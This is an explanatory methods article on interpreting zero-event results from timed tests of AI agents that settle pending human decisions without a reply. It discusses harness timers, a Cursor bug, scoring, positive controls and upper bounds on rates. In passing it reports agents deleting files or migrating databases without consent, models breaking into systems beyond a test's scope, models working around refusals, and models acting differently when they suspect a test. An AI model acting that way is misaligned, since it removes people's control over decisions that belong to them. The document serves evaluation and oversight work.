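# Reporting and interpreting null results from time-limited evaluations of AI agents

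## What it means when a timed test of an AI agent finds nothing

A null result means that testers looked for a particular behaviour and recorded it zero times. Tests of AI agents easily end this way. Testing costs money, so every test has to stop at some point, and the behaviours people most want to rule out are usually ones that a well-built agent rarely or never shows. One example is an agent making a decision that it should have left to a human. After a null result, the testers have to work out what they can claim from the zero count and the stopping time.

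### Agents, harnesses and pending decisions

A language model on its own produces only text. Before it can edit a file or fill in a web form, a second program has to give it the task, extract the actions specified in each reply, perform them, return the results, and repeat this until the task is finished. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this second program the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes an agent as a system built on a language model that acts through such a harness, which both enables and limits its actions.

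Part of the harness's job is to separate what the agent may do freely from what needs a person's permission. Gertler and colleagues give the example of a research agent that searches the web and reads pages without asking, but needs its user's approval to sign in to a site, upload a file or submit a form. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows a typical permission request. The request displays the command the agent would run and a short description of its purpose, and the user can choose yes, no, or yes without being asked again about similar commands.

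Agents also stop to ask questions. Anthropic's guide for developers describes both requests for permission and clarifying questions, such as which database a new project should use. In both cases, the software pauses until it gets an answer, and the pause can last indefinitely. During the pause there is a pending decision, which is a choice that the agent has put to a human, or must leave to one, and that nobody has made yet.

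Auto-resolution occurs when the model, or the software around it (the harness), settles a pending decision without a human's answer. The harness can do this with a timer that picks an option when nobody replies. The model can do it by assuming an answer and carrying on, or by reaching the same end through an action that needs no permission. Someone whose folder has been deleted may see no difference between these routes, but the difference matters to a tester because changing the harness can add or remove a route while the model stays the same. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that, in its cybersecurity evaluations, its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside the scope of the test could fall more than 100-fold when it replaced the research set-up with the harness and instructions of its released products. That is one developer's figure for one evaluation, but it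 is reason enough to tie any test result, including a zero, to the specific model, harness and settings tested.

### Why people test for auto-resolution

Every harness that asks for permission needs a policy for when the user doesn't reply. It can wait indefinitely, which stalls the work, or it can stop waiting after a while and make the decision for the user. Four of the five harnesses that Joshi tested wait indefinitely. The case for a timer is practical. Tsukuboshi's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* describes people who give an agent a long job, leave, and come back to find that it stopped at a question hours ago.

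Claude Code had such a timer in the summer of 2026. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer describes pausing to think when asked to choose between approaches, then finding that the agent had already chosen one and started work. This happened three times before the developer traced it to a 60-second limit. According to Anthropic's release notes from that July, question dialogs no longer continue by themselves unless the user turns the timeout on.

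In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the same thing came from a bug rather than a feature, as Baillie (2026) documented in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. Baillie had the agent put questions on the screen eight times and submitted no answer to any of them. All eight times, the agent eventually received a message that the user had skipped the questions, after delays of 18 minutes to 3 hours and 17 minutes. In an earlier overnight case, the delay was 44 seconds. Cursor's staff confirmed that when an idle network connection dropped, the software closed the open question with an empty result, which it then reported to the agent as "skipped". The agent could not tell this from a real skip, so it went ahead. Where the question was whether to delete files or migrate a database, it did so without anyone's consent. Cursor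 says that from version 3.10 the question stays open.

The 60-second limit and the dropped connection had nothing to do with scheming by the model. Nobody would have found the Cursor fault by studying the model, and a tester who waited ten minutes per question would probably have missed it too.

### An invented example

The hypothetical test below uses the same numbers throughout so that readers can compare different ways of interpreting a result of zero.

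A team wants to know whether its agent ever settles pending decisions on its own (an auto-resolution). It carries out 40 independent runs, each a continuous session from a fresh start until the agent finishes or is cut off. The team watches each run for an observation window of 6 hours. Each run starts with 5 pending decisions, such as a request to delete an old folder or a choice between two databases, and nobody answers them. Across the whole test, the team watches 200 decisions over 240 agent-hours and records zero auto-resolutions.

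### Five explanations of the zero

Any of the following would have produced that record.

- The behaviour cannot happen. The harness may contain no path from an unanswered request to an action. Joshi proposes exactly this as a rule for harness builders: while the harness is running, it never answers an approval request by itself. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the harness enforces the permission rules, so no instruction to the model can loosen them. "Cannot" usually covers less than it seems to, though. The same documentation warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push" does not catch the same operation in a different spelling.
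- The behaviour is possible but rare, and 200 decisions were too few to meet it.
- The conditions for it never arose. The Cursor bug needed a dropped connection. On a laboratory machine with a perfectly steady network, a tester could repeat the experiment for months and see nothing. Or perhaps the agent had plenty of other work for six hours and never needed any of the five answers, which gave the model no reason to supply one.
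- It happened and nobody saw it. In the Cursor case the question stayed on the screen after the agent had moved on. A tester watching the screen would have marked the decision as still pending, and a tester reading the log would have found a skip by the user and might have marked it as a human's answer. Both would have written down zero.
- It needs more time than the window gave. With a 15-minute window Baillie's eight trials would have produced no events, with a one-hour window two, and with a six-hour window all eight. The invented team would have caught that bug, had its connections dropped in the same way. It would not have caught a timer set to eight hours.

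Several of these explanations can hold at once, and they call for different remedies. Another 40 runs of the same kind would help mainly if the event is rare, because the team would be repeating the same scoring method, the same steady network and the same stop after six hours. To address the other explanations, the team has to check the scoring on a case where it knows the event occurred, create the missing conditions on purpose, or watch for longer. Evidence that the event is impossible comes mostly from the design of the harness, and a count of zero is only consistent with that explanation.

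### "Not observed", "rarer than X" and "does not happen"

Test reports easily confuse three statements that need very different support. One of them, "We observed no auto-resolutions in 200 decisions", describes the record, and it would be true even if the scoring method could not detect any auto-resolutions. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a short note for medical researchers, Altman and Bland (1995) recommend that people who are told there is no evidence for something first ask whether there is any information at all.

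"The rate of auto-resolution is below X" is an inference. It requires a value for X, a confidence level, and the assumptions that the test would have recorded the events and that its runs resemble the ones the claim is about. X is an upper limit, the highest rate still compatible with the record at that confidence level. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this limit for a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57 percent, about one in 174, at 95 percent confidence. For rare harms, Kaur wants laboratories to publish that figure instead of the statement that they saw no harmful outputs, which sounds better but is less informative.

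Even when a report states the upper limit, people can assume the true rate is lower. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers for any sign of independent verification and found none, with an upper limit of 27.8 percent. Navaie takes this to establish that the practice cannot be common in the field, but the result is consistent with a rate of one paper in four, which plenty of people would call fairly common. Finding none in ten papers can rule out that most papers show the practice, and perhaps that a third do, but it cannot establish that hardly any do.

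"It does not happen" is a claim about every run, under every condition, for any length of time. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can provide that assurance for a general-purpose system, because the situations it may meet are in effect unlimited. A team that still wants to make the claim has to argue from how the harness works, and the claim then covers only that mechanism. An engineer can check the code to confirm that the harness has no timer that answers questions, but not that the agent never settles a human's decision.

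### Null results and inconclusive ones

Altman and Bland objected to the word "negative". Medical researchers used it for trials that had found no statistically significant difference between two treatments, and readers took it to mean that the trials had shown there was no difference. One of Altman and Bland's examples was a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had a 5 percent chance of reaching a significant result even if the difference the doctors cared about was real. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates as much as 20 percentage points apart.

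Their other example had larger consequences. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, reached statistical significance, and the custom of the time was to call the other nineteen "negative". Pooled, the trials showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the individual non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognized streptokinase's value. Nine years later, Alderson (2004) was still asking researchers to report uncertain results as uncertain, in an editorial that borrowed their title, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*.

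These trials compared two groups of patients, whereas a count of zero auto-resolutions involves no comparison. The same mistake is still possible, because in both cases the reader needs to know whether the study would have shown the effect if it existed. A null result describes what was recorded, and whether it is also inconclusive depends on the question being asked. Suppose the invented team asks whether its agent settles one pending decision in ten within six hours. A test of 200 decisions would almost certainly have recorded at least one auto-resolution by such an agent, provided the scoring works, so the answer is no and the result is conclusive. If the team asks instead about a rate of one in a thousand, an agent with that rate would pass the same test about four times in five, assuming the decisions behave independently. The team should then report that it has learned very little about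 whether its agent has that rate.

### When absence does count as evidence

A failure to find something can count as evidence that it doesn't exist, although people sometimes quote the title of Altman and Bland's note, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", as though it never could. How much it counts depends on how likely the search was to succeed. The article *Missing data as data* gives an example. If 99 percent of a city's people report that they had no burglary, that is much better evidence that burglary is rare there than the same report from 10 percent, assuming that people answer truthfully. Wide coverage makes a search more likely to succeed, and so does good method. In *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, a retrovirus specialist discusses a study that looked for the virus XMRV in people with chronic fatigue syndrome and did not find it. The study's title claimed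 only an absence of evidence, but the specialist was willing to call the result "firm evidence of absence" because the laboratory had tested properly blinded samples.

The standard significance test is poorly suited to interpreting a null result. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), written for biologists, explains that a p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it, while other methods, such as confidence intervals and likelihood ratios, can support it. Kaur uses likelihood ratios to show how much the value of a clean record depends on the harm rates being compared. In a test of 520 prompts, zero harmful answers is about 14 times more probable from a model with a harm rate of 0.5% than from one with a rate of 1%, which is substantial evidence for the safer model. If both rates are ten times lower, the same result is only about 1.3 times more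 probable from the safer model.

The invented team's finding of zero cases in 200 decisions is very strong evidence against a timer that settles every unanswered question after an hour. Such a timer would have fired on all 200 decisions, and the team would have had to miss it every time. The same result is hardly any evidence against a fault that affects one decision in several thousand, or one that occurs only when a connection drops.

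## Defining the event, the opportunities and the clock

Two people could read the invented team's logs and disagree about whether the count of zero is right. Suppose the agent writes a configuration file for one of two databases while it waits to hear which one to use. One reader calls this preparation and the other calls it a decision. The team has to settle such cases before the test, because afterwards everyone will know which interpretation keeps the count at zero.

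### A definition that two scorers would apply alike

For the invented test, a workable definition would be:

*An auto-resolution occurs when, before a person has replied to a decision on the list, the harness records an answer to it from any other source, or the agent acts on one of the possible answers or reports the matter as decided.*

The team lists in advance which decisions belong to a human, whether or not the agent asks about them. If the team counted only requests, an agent that never asked would get a perfect score of zero while making every decision itself. The list leaves out anything the user has already allowed with a standing "yes, don't ask again".

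Reading the manuals of both databases doesn't depend on which one is chosen, so it is not an event. Writing a configuration file for one of them is an event, even though the agent could delete the file later. Scorers can note in a separate column whether the action was reversible. The wording about reporting covers cases where the agent finishes without touching the old folder. If its final report lists the deletion as awaiting approval, the decision is still pending. If the agent writes that it decided to keep the folder, the decision has been made, but a scorer who only checked whether the folder exists would miss it.

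Two scorers can test the wording by labelling the same practice logs separately and comparing their labels. Some logs must contain real or staged auto-resolutions. Otherwise both scorers will record zero events and agree perfectly, even if neither would recognise an auto-resolution.

Scorers should also decide first whether the event happened and then by which route, because agreement tends to drop as labels get finer. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three language models labelled agent logs with a shared codebook, and all three gave the same action and sub-action to 330 of 523 matched passages (63 percent). In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had cheaper language models audit the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents at the command line. Pairs of models reached a kappa of 0.55 to 0.77 on whether a task was defective (1 is perfect agreement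 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but only 0.21 to 0.41 on whether the cause was an outside change since the benchmark's release. Whether yes-or-no scoring is better than graded scoring in general is still an open question, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026).

### Who or what gave the answer

Once scorers have found an event, they need to label its route, because each route has a different fix.

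If the model acts without an answer, the harness's record may still show the request as open. Scorers can find these events only by comparing the agent's actions with the list of decisions.

Joshi lists three policies for an approval request that nobody answers. The harness can deny the request after a timeout, wait indefinitely, or send one reminder and then wait indefinitely. The harness answers for the person only under the first policy, and that answer appears in the record.

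An automatic denial still counts under the definition above, even though refusing to delete a folder is usually safer than deleting it. A user who comes back ready to say yes finds that the request has already been denied, and Joshi warns that a model may look for a way around a refusal if the message doesn't explain that nobody was there. The scorer can label the event "denied by timer" so that readers don't mistake it for an unauthorised deletion.

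A timer can also run out without settling anything. When a wait expires in *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating many agents, the software passes the unresolved question to a supervising agent rather than treating the missing reply as acceptance. The expiry is therefore not an event, but a supervisor's answer to a question meant for a human would be one. It is also not an event when the user presses Stop and the harness withdraws the request. Joshi's harness then tells the model that the action did not run and that nobody refused it, so the model may ask again. If it does, the team should count both requests as one decision. A restart can look similar but be an event. Joshi describes a program that answers a request with "cancel" as it closes, which the software later reads as a refusal.

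Stale answers are harder to spot because the log contains a real human click. Some harnesses keep a single slot for the current request, so a user's yes to listing a folder may be applied to a deletion request that appeared a moment later. Other harnesses, according to Joshi, give each request its own identifier and reject any answer whose identifier is unknown or already used. The definition covers this case by requiring that the person replied to that particular decision, but scorers can apply it only if the log shows which request was on the screen when the person clicked.

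If a second model approves an action on the user's behalf, the scorer counts the approval as an auto-resolution and gives it its own label. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such model, a classifier that substitutes for a human approver.

Software can collect part of this evidence. *Transect* (2026), a tool for reading long agent logs, extracts recorded human answers and approval decisions without using a language model. But its accuracy depends on what the harness recorded, and Cursor's harness recorded a dropped connection as a skip by the user.

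### What "tested" means for a rule about never

Joshi gives the tag "Tested" to the rule that a running harness never automatically answers an approval request. For a rule about every case, Joshi defines "Tested" to mean that a test existed and passed, with no counterexample in the cases tried, so the tag is a null result.

The tests that Joshi lists for approval requests include pressing Stop and then trying to approve, quitting with a request open, and checking reminders on a fake clock. None of them leaves a request open for hours of real time to see whether anything answers it. Joshi doesn't report how many requests there were or how long each stayed open. The model in these tests was a script that replayed prepared replies, so they test how the harness behaves, not whether a real model would go ahead without an answer.

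The words "while the harness runs" also do not cover restarts, for which Joshi records a failing test in which the model received the wrong text about the request that had been open. A tag such as "no automatic answer to 200 requests, each open for six hours on a real clock" would be clumsier but more useful to readers.

### Runs, decisions and hours

The invented team can state its exposure, the total amount it watched, in four units.

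| Unit | Amount | Claim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 40 | How often a six-hour session contains at least one auto-resolution |
| Decisions | 200 (40 runs × 5) | How often a decision that stays open for six hours gets settled without a human |
| Agent-hours | 240 (40 runs × 6) | How often per hour a fault strikes a running agent, however many questions are open |
| Decision-hours | 1,200 (200 decisions × 6) | How often per hour of waiting an open decision gets settled |

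These are four descriptions of the same evidence, though 1,200 sounds much more impressive than 40. The right unit depends on how the event would come about and who will use the result. A dropped connection could close all five questions in a session at once, so for that fault the five decisions amount to one chance, and the team should count runs or agent-hours. A model that considers each question separately has five chances per run, so decisions are the better unit. Someone who starts one long session a day needs a result per session, while a company with thousands of open approval requests needs one per decision.

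A total in decision-hours doesn't show how long each decision was watched. Watching 1,200 decisions for one hour each gives 1,200 decision-hours, and so does watching 50 decisions for a full day each, but only the second test could catch a timer set to eight hours. Reports therefore need to give the observation window beside any figure in hours.

In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) propose a benchmark for how harnesses wait. They ask for the denominator behind every percentage and a small-sample warning on any rate from fewer than about 100 runs. The invented test has 40 runs, so it would get that warning, and quoting its 200 decisions instead would not justify removing it. The team should choose its main unit before the test and report the others alongside it.

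### Wall-clock time, steps and simulated time

"Six hours" can mean six hours of wall-clock time, which is what most network connections and timers use. *Setting Limits*, part of UK AISI's documentation for the Inspect testing software, distinguishes this kind of time limit from a working limit, which excludes time spent waiting for things like a model connection. The working limit is fairer for comparing agents on a busy server, but a harness's timer keeps running during those waits. Working time can also be too low because, as UK AISI notes elsewhere in the documentation, it omits work that one part of the agent does while another part waits.

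A step is one request to the model plus the tool use that follows. Each step gives the model another chance to act on an open question, so steps are a natural measure for claims about the model. An agent that stops at a question and waits takes no steps, so waiting six hours gives the model no more chances to act than waiting six seconds. To test whether the model gets impatient, the team has to give the agent other work while the questions stay open, and report how many steps it took.

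Steps can take different amounts of time. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated business for up to 4,000 turns. Checking a balance takes 10 simulated minutes and opening a store takes 60, so a simulated working day of 600 minutes has room for 60 balance checks or 10 store openings.

Simulated time makes long tests practical. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents work through several weeks of replayed events on a clock that moves only when the agent waits. *SCLATE* (2026) includes a run in which the agent had nothing to do and the software moved the clock forward 102 seconds without any real time passing. Simulated time is a good way to test a harness's question timer if the timer reads the simulated clock, because an eight-hour timer would fire within moments.

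Fast-forwarding does not test anything that runs on a different clock. The Cursor fault needed a real connection to sit idle for minutes of real time, so a jump of six simulated hours would have given the connection no time to drop. Fast-forwarding would also miss expiring logins and programs that slowly run out of memory. Joshi lists "a fake clock hid a real wait" among the reasons tests passed while the installed application was wrong. Hunt and colleagues warn that their simulated clock and simulated person may hide behaviour that appears only with real delays or real people.

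Speeding up only part of the system can reverse a result. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor something over a long period, has a speed setting that can make an event planned for the 30th second happen at the 15th. If that event were the user's answer and the harness had a timer of 20 real seconds, the timer would fire first at normal speed and answer for the user. At double speed, the user would answer first and the test would record zero auto-resolutions.

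The simulated clock may also continue after the agent has stopped. In *SynthDCB* (2026), which tests agents that control household-style devices, the agent's part ends as soon as it signals that it has finished, but the simulation can continue to a fixed end point. The remaining simulated hours don't count as exposure because the agent can no longer act.

### Runs that crashed, timed out or never reached a decision

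Unlike the invented test, real tests usually lose some runs to infrastructure failures. Buchanan and colleagues kept only trials that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. They excluded roughly 27 percent of the original trials because of failures such as crashed sandboxes, login errors and interruptions at the model provider. At that rate, a team would have to start about 55 runs to keep 40.

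This filter makes sense for measuring skill, because an agent shouldn't lose marks when a server fails. But it is risky for a null result about auto-resolution. The Cursor fault was an infrastructure failure, so a team that excluded every run with a connection problem would have excluded the runs in which the software answered for the user. Before excluding a crashed run, scorers should check it for events up to the crash and, if they can, check how the harness handled open requests while shutting down. The report should give the number of excluded runs and the reasons for excluding them.

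A run that crashes partway still provides some exposure. Suppose four of the invented team's 40 runs had crashed after two hours, with complete logs up to that point. The team would then have observed 224 agent-hours and 1,120 decision-hours, with 180 decisions open for the full six hours and 20 for two. If the logs of those four runs were lost, the team would have zero events in 180 decisions and 20 decisions with unknown outcomes, which it should not count as non-events.

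Runs that hit a time limit are not a random sample either. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), stops each run after five hours and scores whatever the agent has produced. Only 3.8 percent of runs reached that limit, and they scored an average of 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others. The limit was reached in 6.4 percent of runs on the hardest tasks and about 3 percent on the rest. Among harnesses with any runs that reached the limit, the share ranged from 0.3 to 5.7 percent. Dropping these runs would disproportionately remove attempts at hard tasks, where an agent may be more likely to get stuck and need a human.

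Time limits also affect how many decision points an agent reaches. In Buchanan and colleagues' trials, more than half of all failures were timeouts, and giving agents up to 32 times as long closed most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running the same model. Under the same time limit, a slow agent could look safer than a fast one because it reached fewer decision points.

Scorers need to check what a timed-out run left behind. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8 percent of the timed-out trials they graded had completed the task. An agent's commands can also keep running after the run ends. Joshi tried three times to interrupt a 30-second command after four seconds. Each time, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion. A scorer who relied on that report could miss a later effect, such as a deleted folder.

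In the invented test, every run reaches the six-hour limit with all five decisions still open. Statisticians call such runs censored because observation ended before any event occurred. The team knows only that each decision stayed pending for at least six hours. *OfficeTown* (2026), a simulation of an office staffed by agents, similarly records requests still open at the target time as unfinished.

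Whether to count a run that never reaches a pending decision depends on the unit. The run belongs in the total if the claim is about ordinary sessions, but if the claim is about decisions, including it would make the test look larger than it was. Joshi handled this correctly when checking the harness against its own list of rules. The check used a mode in which the harness refuses anything that needs approval instead of asking, so no approval requests appeared, and Joshi marked the rules about them "not tested" rather than "holds".

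## Checking that the behaviour could have occurred and been seen

In the invented test, all 200 decisions stayed open for the full six hours. Before the team can interpret its result of zero, it has to check that the agent could have settled those decisions and that the scorers would have noticed if it had.

### Could the agent have acted?

An agent that is bad at its job will pass most tests of this kind. If it gets stuck on the first step, it never reaches the folder it might have deleted. In *Unfinished-Bench*, a test of whether agents break workplace rules to finish a job, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of one weak model's clean record to its failure to do the work. They also ran a version of every scenario without the rule, so that the same action was allowed. The invented team can run a simpler check by adding a few runs in which a person approves the deletion, then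 watching whether the agent deletes the folder. If the agent can't delete it even then, it could not have done so in the original runs.

The agent also has to reach the point where it needs the answer. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fed agents false information through their tools and tested whether they relied on it despite contrary evidence. It used only cases in which an agent could have seen that evidence in time. Even so, of the 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and the evidence appeared, the evidence appeared in time in only 17. In the other 27, the agent had already used the false information by then.

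The invented team should therefore mark, for each decision, whether the agent ever reached work that depended on the answer. If the agent reached such work for only 120 of the 200 decisions, the team can use only those 120 to support a claim about how the model behaves when it is stuck. It can still use all 200 for a claim about a timer in the harness, because a timer runs whether or not the agent needs the answer.

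The test environment can also prevent the event. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk that pays out even if the agent never checked whether the customer was eligible, as a real payment system would. If the invented team had run its agent in a sandbox with deletion switched off, the zero would mostly describe the sandbox. (If the real product switches deletion off too, the block is part of what the team is testing.)

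Missing tools have a similar effect. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked AI assistants to open files one at a time. None complied while they had a tool for handing the work off in bulk, but when Shin removed such tools, compliance rose to about 75 percent. Testing only without these tools would have made the assistants seem far more compliant than they were.

The choice of task also affects how likely a test is to detect a behaviour. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran customer-service agents through 2,160 simulated conversations. Without added safeguards, the agents made database changes that company policy forbade in 19.3 percent of airline conversations but only 0.8 percent of retail ones. At the retail rate, a test of 200 conversations would find no forbidden changes about one time in five.

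### Assay sensitivity

The FDA's *E10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, the US text of an international guideline from 2000, defines a trial's assay sensitivity as its ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

When a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have shown that it does. In depression, anxiety and several other conditions, drugs that doctors consider effective often fail to beat a placebo, even in well-run trials. One remedy is to add a third group that receives a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial was able to show an effect, so the result counts against the new drug. If neither beats the placebo, the trial has shown very little about the new drug.

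The known drug is a positive control, a case in which the effect should appear if the test works. Kaur asks AI testers to use one too, by measuring how often their procedure brings out a capability in a reference model known to have it. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but hardly ever publish that rate, so readers cannot judge how much evidence a null result provides.

The FDA guideline also warns that researchers have less incentive to run a careful trial when they want to show that two drugs are equally good than when they want to show that a drug works, because most errors hide differences. A team hoping for zero auto-resolutions similarly has less incentive to be careful, since a vague definition or a tired scorer will lower the count.

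### Running a positive control

The hypothetical team copies ordinary logs and changes 20 pending decisions in the copies into auto-resolutions, four for each of five routes: a timer supplies the answer, a dropped connection is counted as a skip, the model goes ahead by itself, a stale click approves the wrong request, and a second model approves the request.

Writing these events in by hand can leave later entries that no longer fit. Mohammadi instead changed one step of a correct run and replayed it, so that the environment produced everything that followed. Somebody also has to check that the planted event is really there. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, needed medical notes with one fact missing. Of their 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 71 passed inspection. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the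 note or the note no longer read naturally. A planted auto-resolution would fail in the same way if the editor deleted a person's "yes" from the request but left it in a later summary.

The team keeps the unaltered version of each log as a clean twin. Without twins, a scoring method can appear to detect events when it is only flagging many logs. Mohammadi showed a language model the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and the model flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faults in four categories. But it hadn't detected them. The faults didn't change the reply, so the model read the same text in the clean twins and flagged the twins just as often. A smaller model flagged 397 of 400 logs, which gave it a detection rate of 99 percent.

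Over-flagging also happens outside planted tests. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judge called 77 percent of cases violations, while human annotators called 20 percent violations. The judge missed only 4 real violations but raised 121 false alarms. A team using that judge could still report zero violations if a person reviewed and dismissed every alarm. The positive control would then have to test that review too, because the reviewer could dismiss a real violation.

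Next, the team mixes the altered logs and their twins in among the real ones and has them all scored blind, using the same instructions as the test itself. The instructions need to match because even a small change can have a large effect. In *One note in three*, a companion study of medical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) changed only a reviewing model's instruction, from strict to lenient, and the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. The same study shows why human scorers need clean logs. One clinician upheld 20 of 21 errors and another upheld 12 of 12, but both also upheld every rejected candidate mixed in with them. The findings may have been nearly all real, or clinicians may tend to accept whatever they are asked to check.

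Finally, the team counts how many planted events reach the final tally. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent that has to get the customer's confirmation before placing an order. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Yet across 220 conversations, the model judge behind the gate wrote 114 notes describing problems with confirmations or the shopping cart. Its scoring form had no category for them, so it marked 113 under "brand voice", and the gate never read the form. Following one planted fault to the final count would have exposed these failures.

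Planted logs test only the scoring. To test the logging as well, the team can run the real harness with a timer that answers after an hour, which should produce five events per run. This is a harder and fairer test than a log in which somebody has typed "answered by timer", because real software can mislabel events. Cursor's software, for example, recorded its own fault as a skip by the user. To test whether the procedure detects a model settling decisions by itself, the team can use a model that it knows does this. Kaur warns that if the model under test behaves differently when it suspects a test, this control will make the procedure look better than it is.

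Planted events may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi's best set-up, a model told to check every step of the log, caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model drove the agent, the same set-up caught 6 of 13 faulty runs, all early stops. Thirteen runs is a small sample, but the drop is large enough that a team should treat its score on planted events as optimistic.

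### Correcting the upper limit for missed events

Suppose the scorers catch 18 of the 20 planted events and flag none of the twins. Their detection sensitivity, the share of real events that they record, is then estimated at 0.90. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between what a scorer records and what is true. With *s* for detection sensitivity and *f* for the share of non-events wrongly recorded as events, it is:

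recorded rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

The last term can't be negative, so the recorded rate divided by *s* is an upper limit on the true rate, whether or not there are false alarms.

If the decisions are independent, zero recorded events in 200 gives an upper limit of 1.487 percent on the recorded rate. Dividing by 0.90 gives an upper limit of 1.65 percent on the true rate.

But 20 planted events don't measure *s* very precisely. Scorers with a true sensitivity of 0.72 would catch 18 or more of them about 5 percent of the time, so 0.72 is the 95 percent lower limit on *s*. Dividing by 0.72 gives 2.07 percent.

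The 2.07 percent limit combines two limits that each have up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10 percent, so the team can claim only 90 percent confidence, not 95. To guarantee 95 percent, the team can calculate both limits at 97.5 percent. This gives 1.83 percent for the recorded rate, 0.68 for *s*, and about 2.7 percent for the true rate. The team can also use simulation. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws plausible values for the recorded rate and both kinds of scoring error 200,000 times and takes the interval from the results.

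That calculation also allows for the possibility that scorers who catch every case in a sample would miss some outside it. If the scorers in the invented example had caught all 20, the 95 percent lower limit on *s* would still be only 0.86. They would need to catch 59 out of 59 for the limit to exceed 0.95.

An average sensitivity can hide a route that the scorers hardly ever catch. Mohammadi planted four invented promises in agents' replies. The step-checking model caught one of them 8 times out of 8 and the other three once in 42 attempts. If both of the hypothetical team's misses were stale clicks, the scorers caught two of the four stale clicks, and their sensitivity to that route could be as low as 0.10. The upper limit for stale clicks would then be about 15 percent. The team has no measured sensitivity for routes it never planted.

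Zhang and colleagues argue that when a gate flags no defects, no correction can recover the true rate. The usual formula turns a recorded zero into an estimate of zero or less, even for their batch with 23 confirmed defects. They conclude that nobody can bound the true rate without independent human data. That is right for their gate, whose sensitivity may be zero. But a team that has measured its scorers' sensitivity already has the independent data and can state an upper limit, although low sensitivity will make that limit high.

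### Logs, model judges and the agent's own account

The scoring method can matter more than any of these corrections. In Im's experiment, human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. A model judge that read the conversations passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, and a stronger model passed 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether the log contained one. The stronger judge also caught all 11 when it was given the policy document, but it then failed most of the correct conversations.

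In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three recent models found one of the five violations that human annotators had identified in 30 runs. The table applies these detection rates to a result of zero recorded events in 200 decisions. Most of the rates are based on only a few events, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Scoring method | Known events | Caught | Upper limit on the true rate |
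|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to the log (Im) | 11 | 11 | 1.5% |
| Model told to check every step (Mohammadi) | 300 (planted) | 257 | 1.7% |
| Stronger model judge (Im) | 11 | 5 | 3.3% |
| Committee of three models (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*) | 5 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Standard model judge (Im) | 11 | 0 or 1 | 16% at best |
| Automatic quality gate (Zhang and colleagues) | 23 | 0 | No limit |

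Published reports usually give a judge's agreement with humans, which can be high even when the judge misses most events. The committee that found one violation in five agreed with the human annotators on 24 of 30 runs. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tests whether office agents leak sensitive information, the judge matched the human consensus 88 percent of the time, but 38 of its 43 errors were missed leaks. Consistency is no better a guide, since Im's judge repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time.

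Auto-resolution is hard for a model judge to detect. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agree well with people on simple checks of coding agents but struggle when they have to follow everything an agent did across a long log. The judge also has to notice that a person's answer is missing. Fox and colleagues gave judges pairs of medical notes, one sound and one flawed. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when it contained something added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when something was missing, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

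Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts that should be there and then looked for each one. Even then, the better of two methods found only 37 percent of the notes with a missing fact. The invented team has an easier job because its list of decisions already exists. For each decision, a program can look for a human reply to the request before the first action that depends on that decision.

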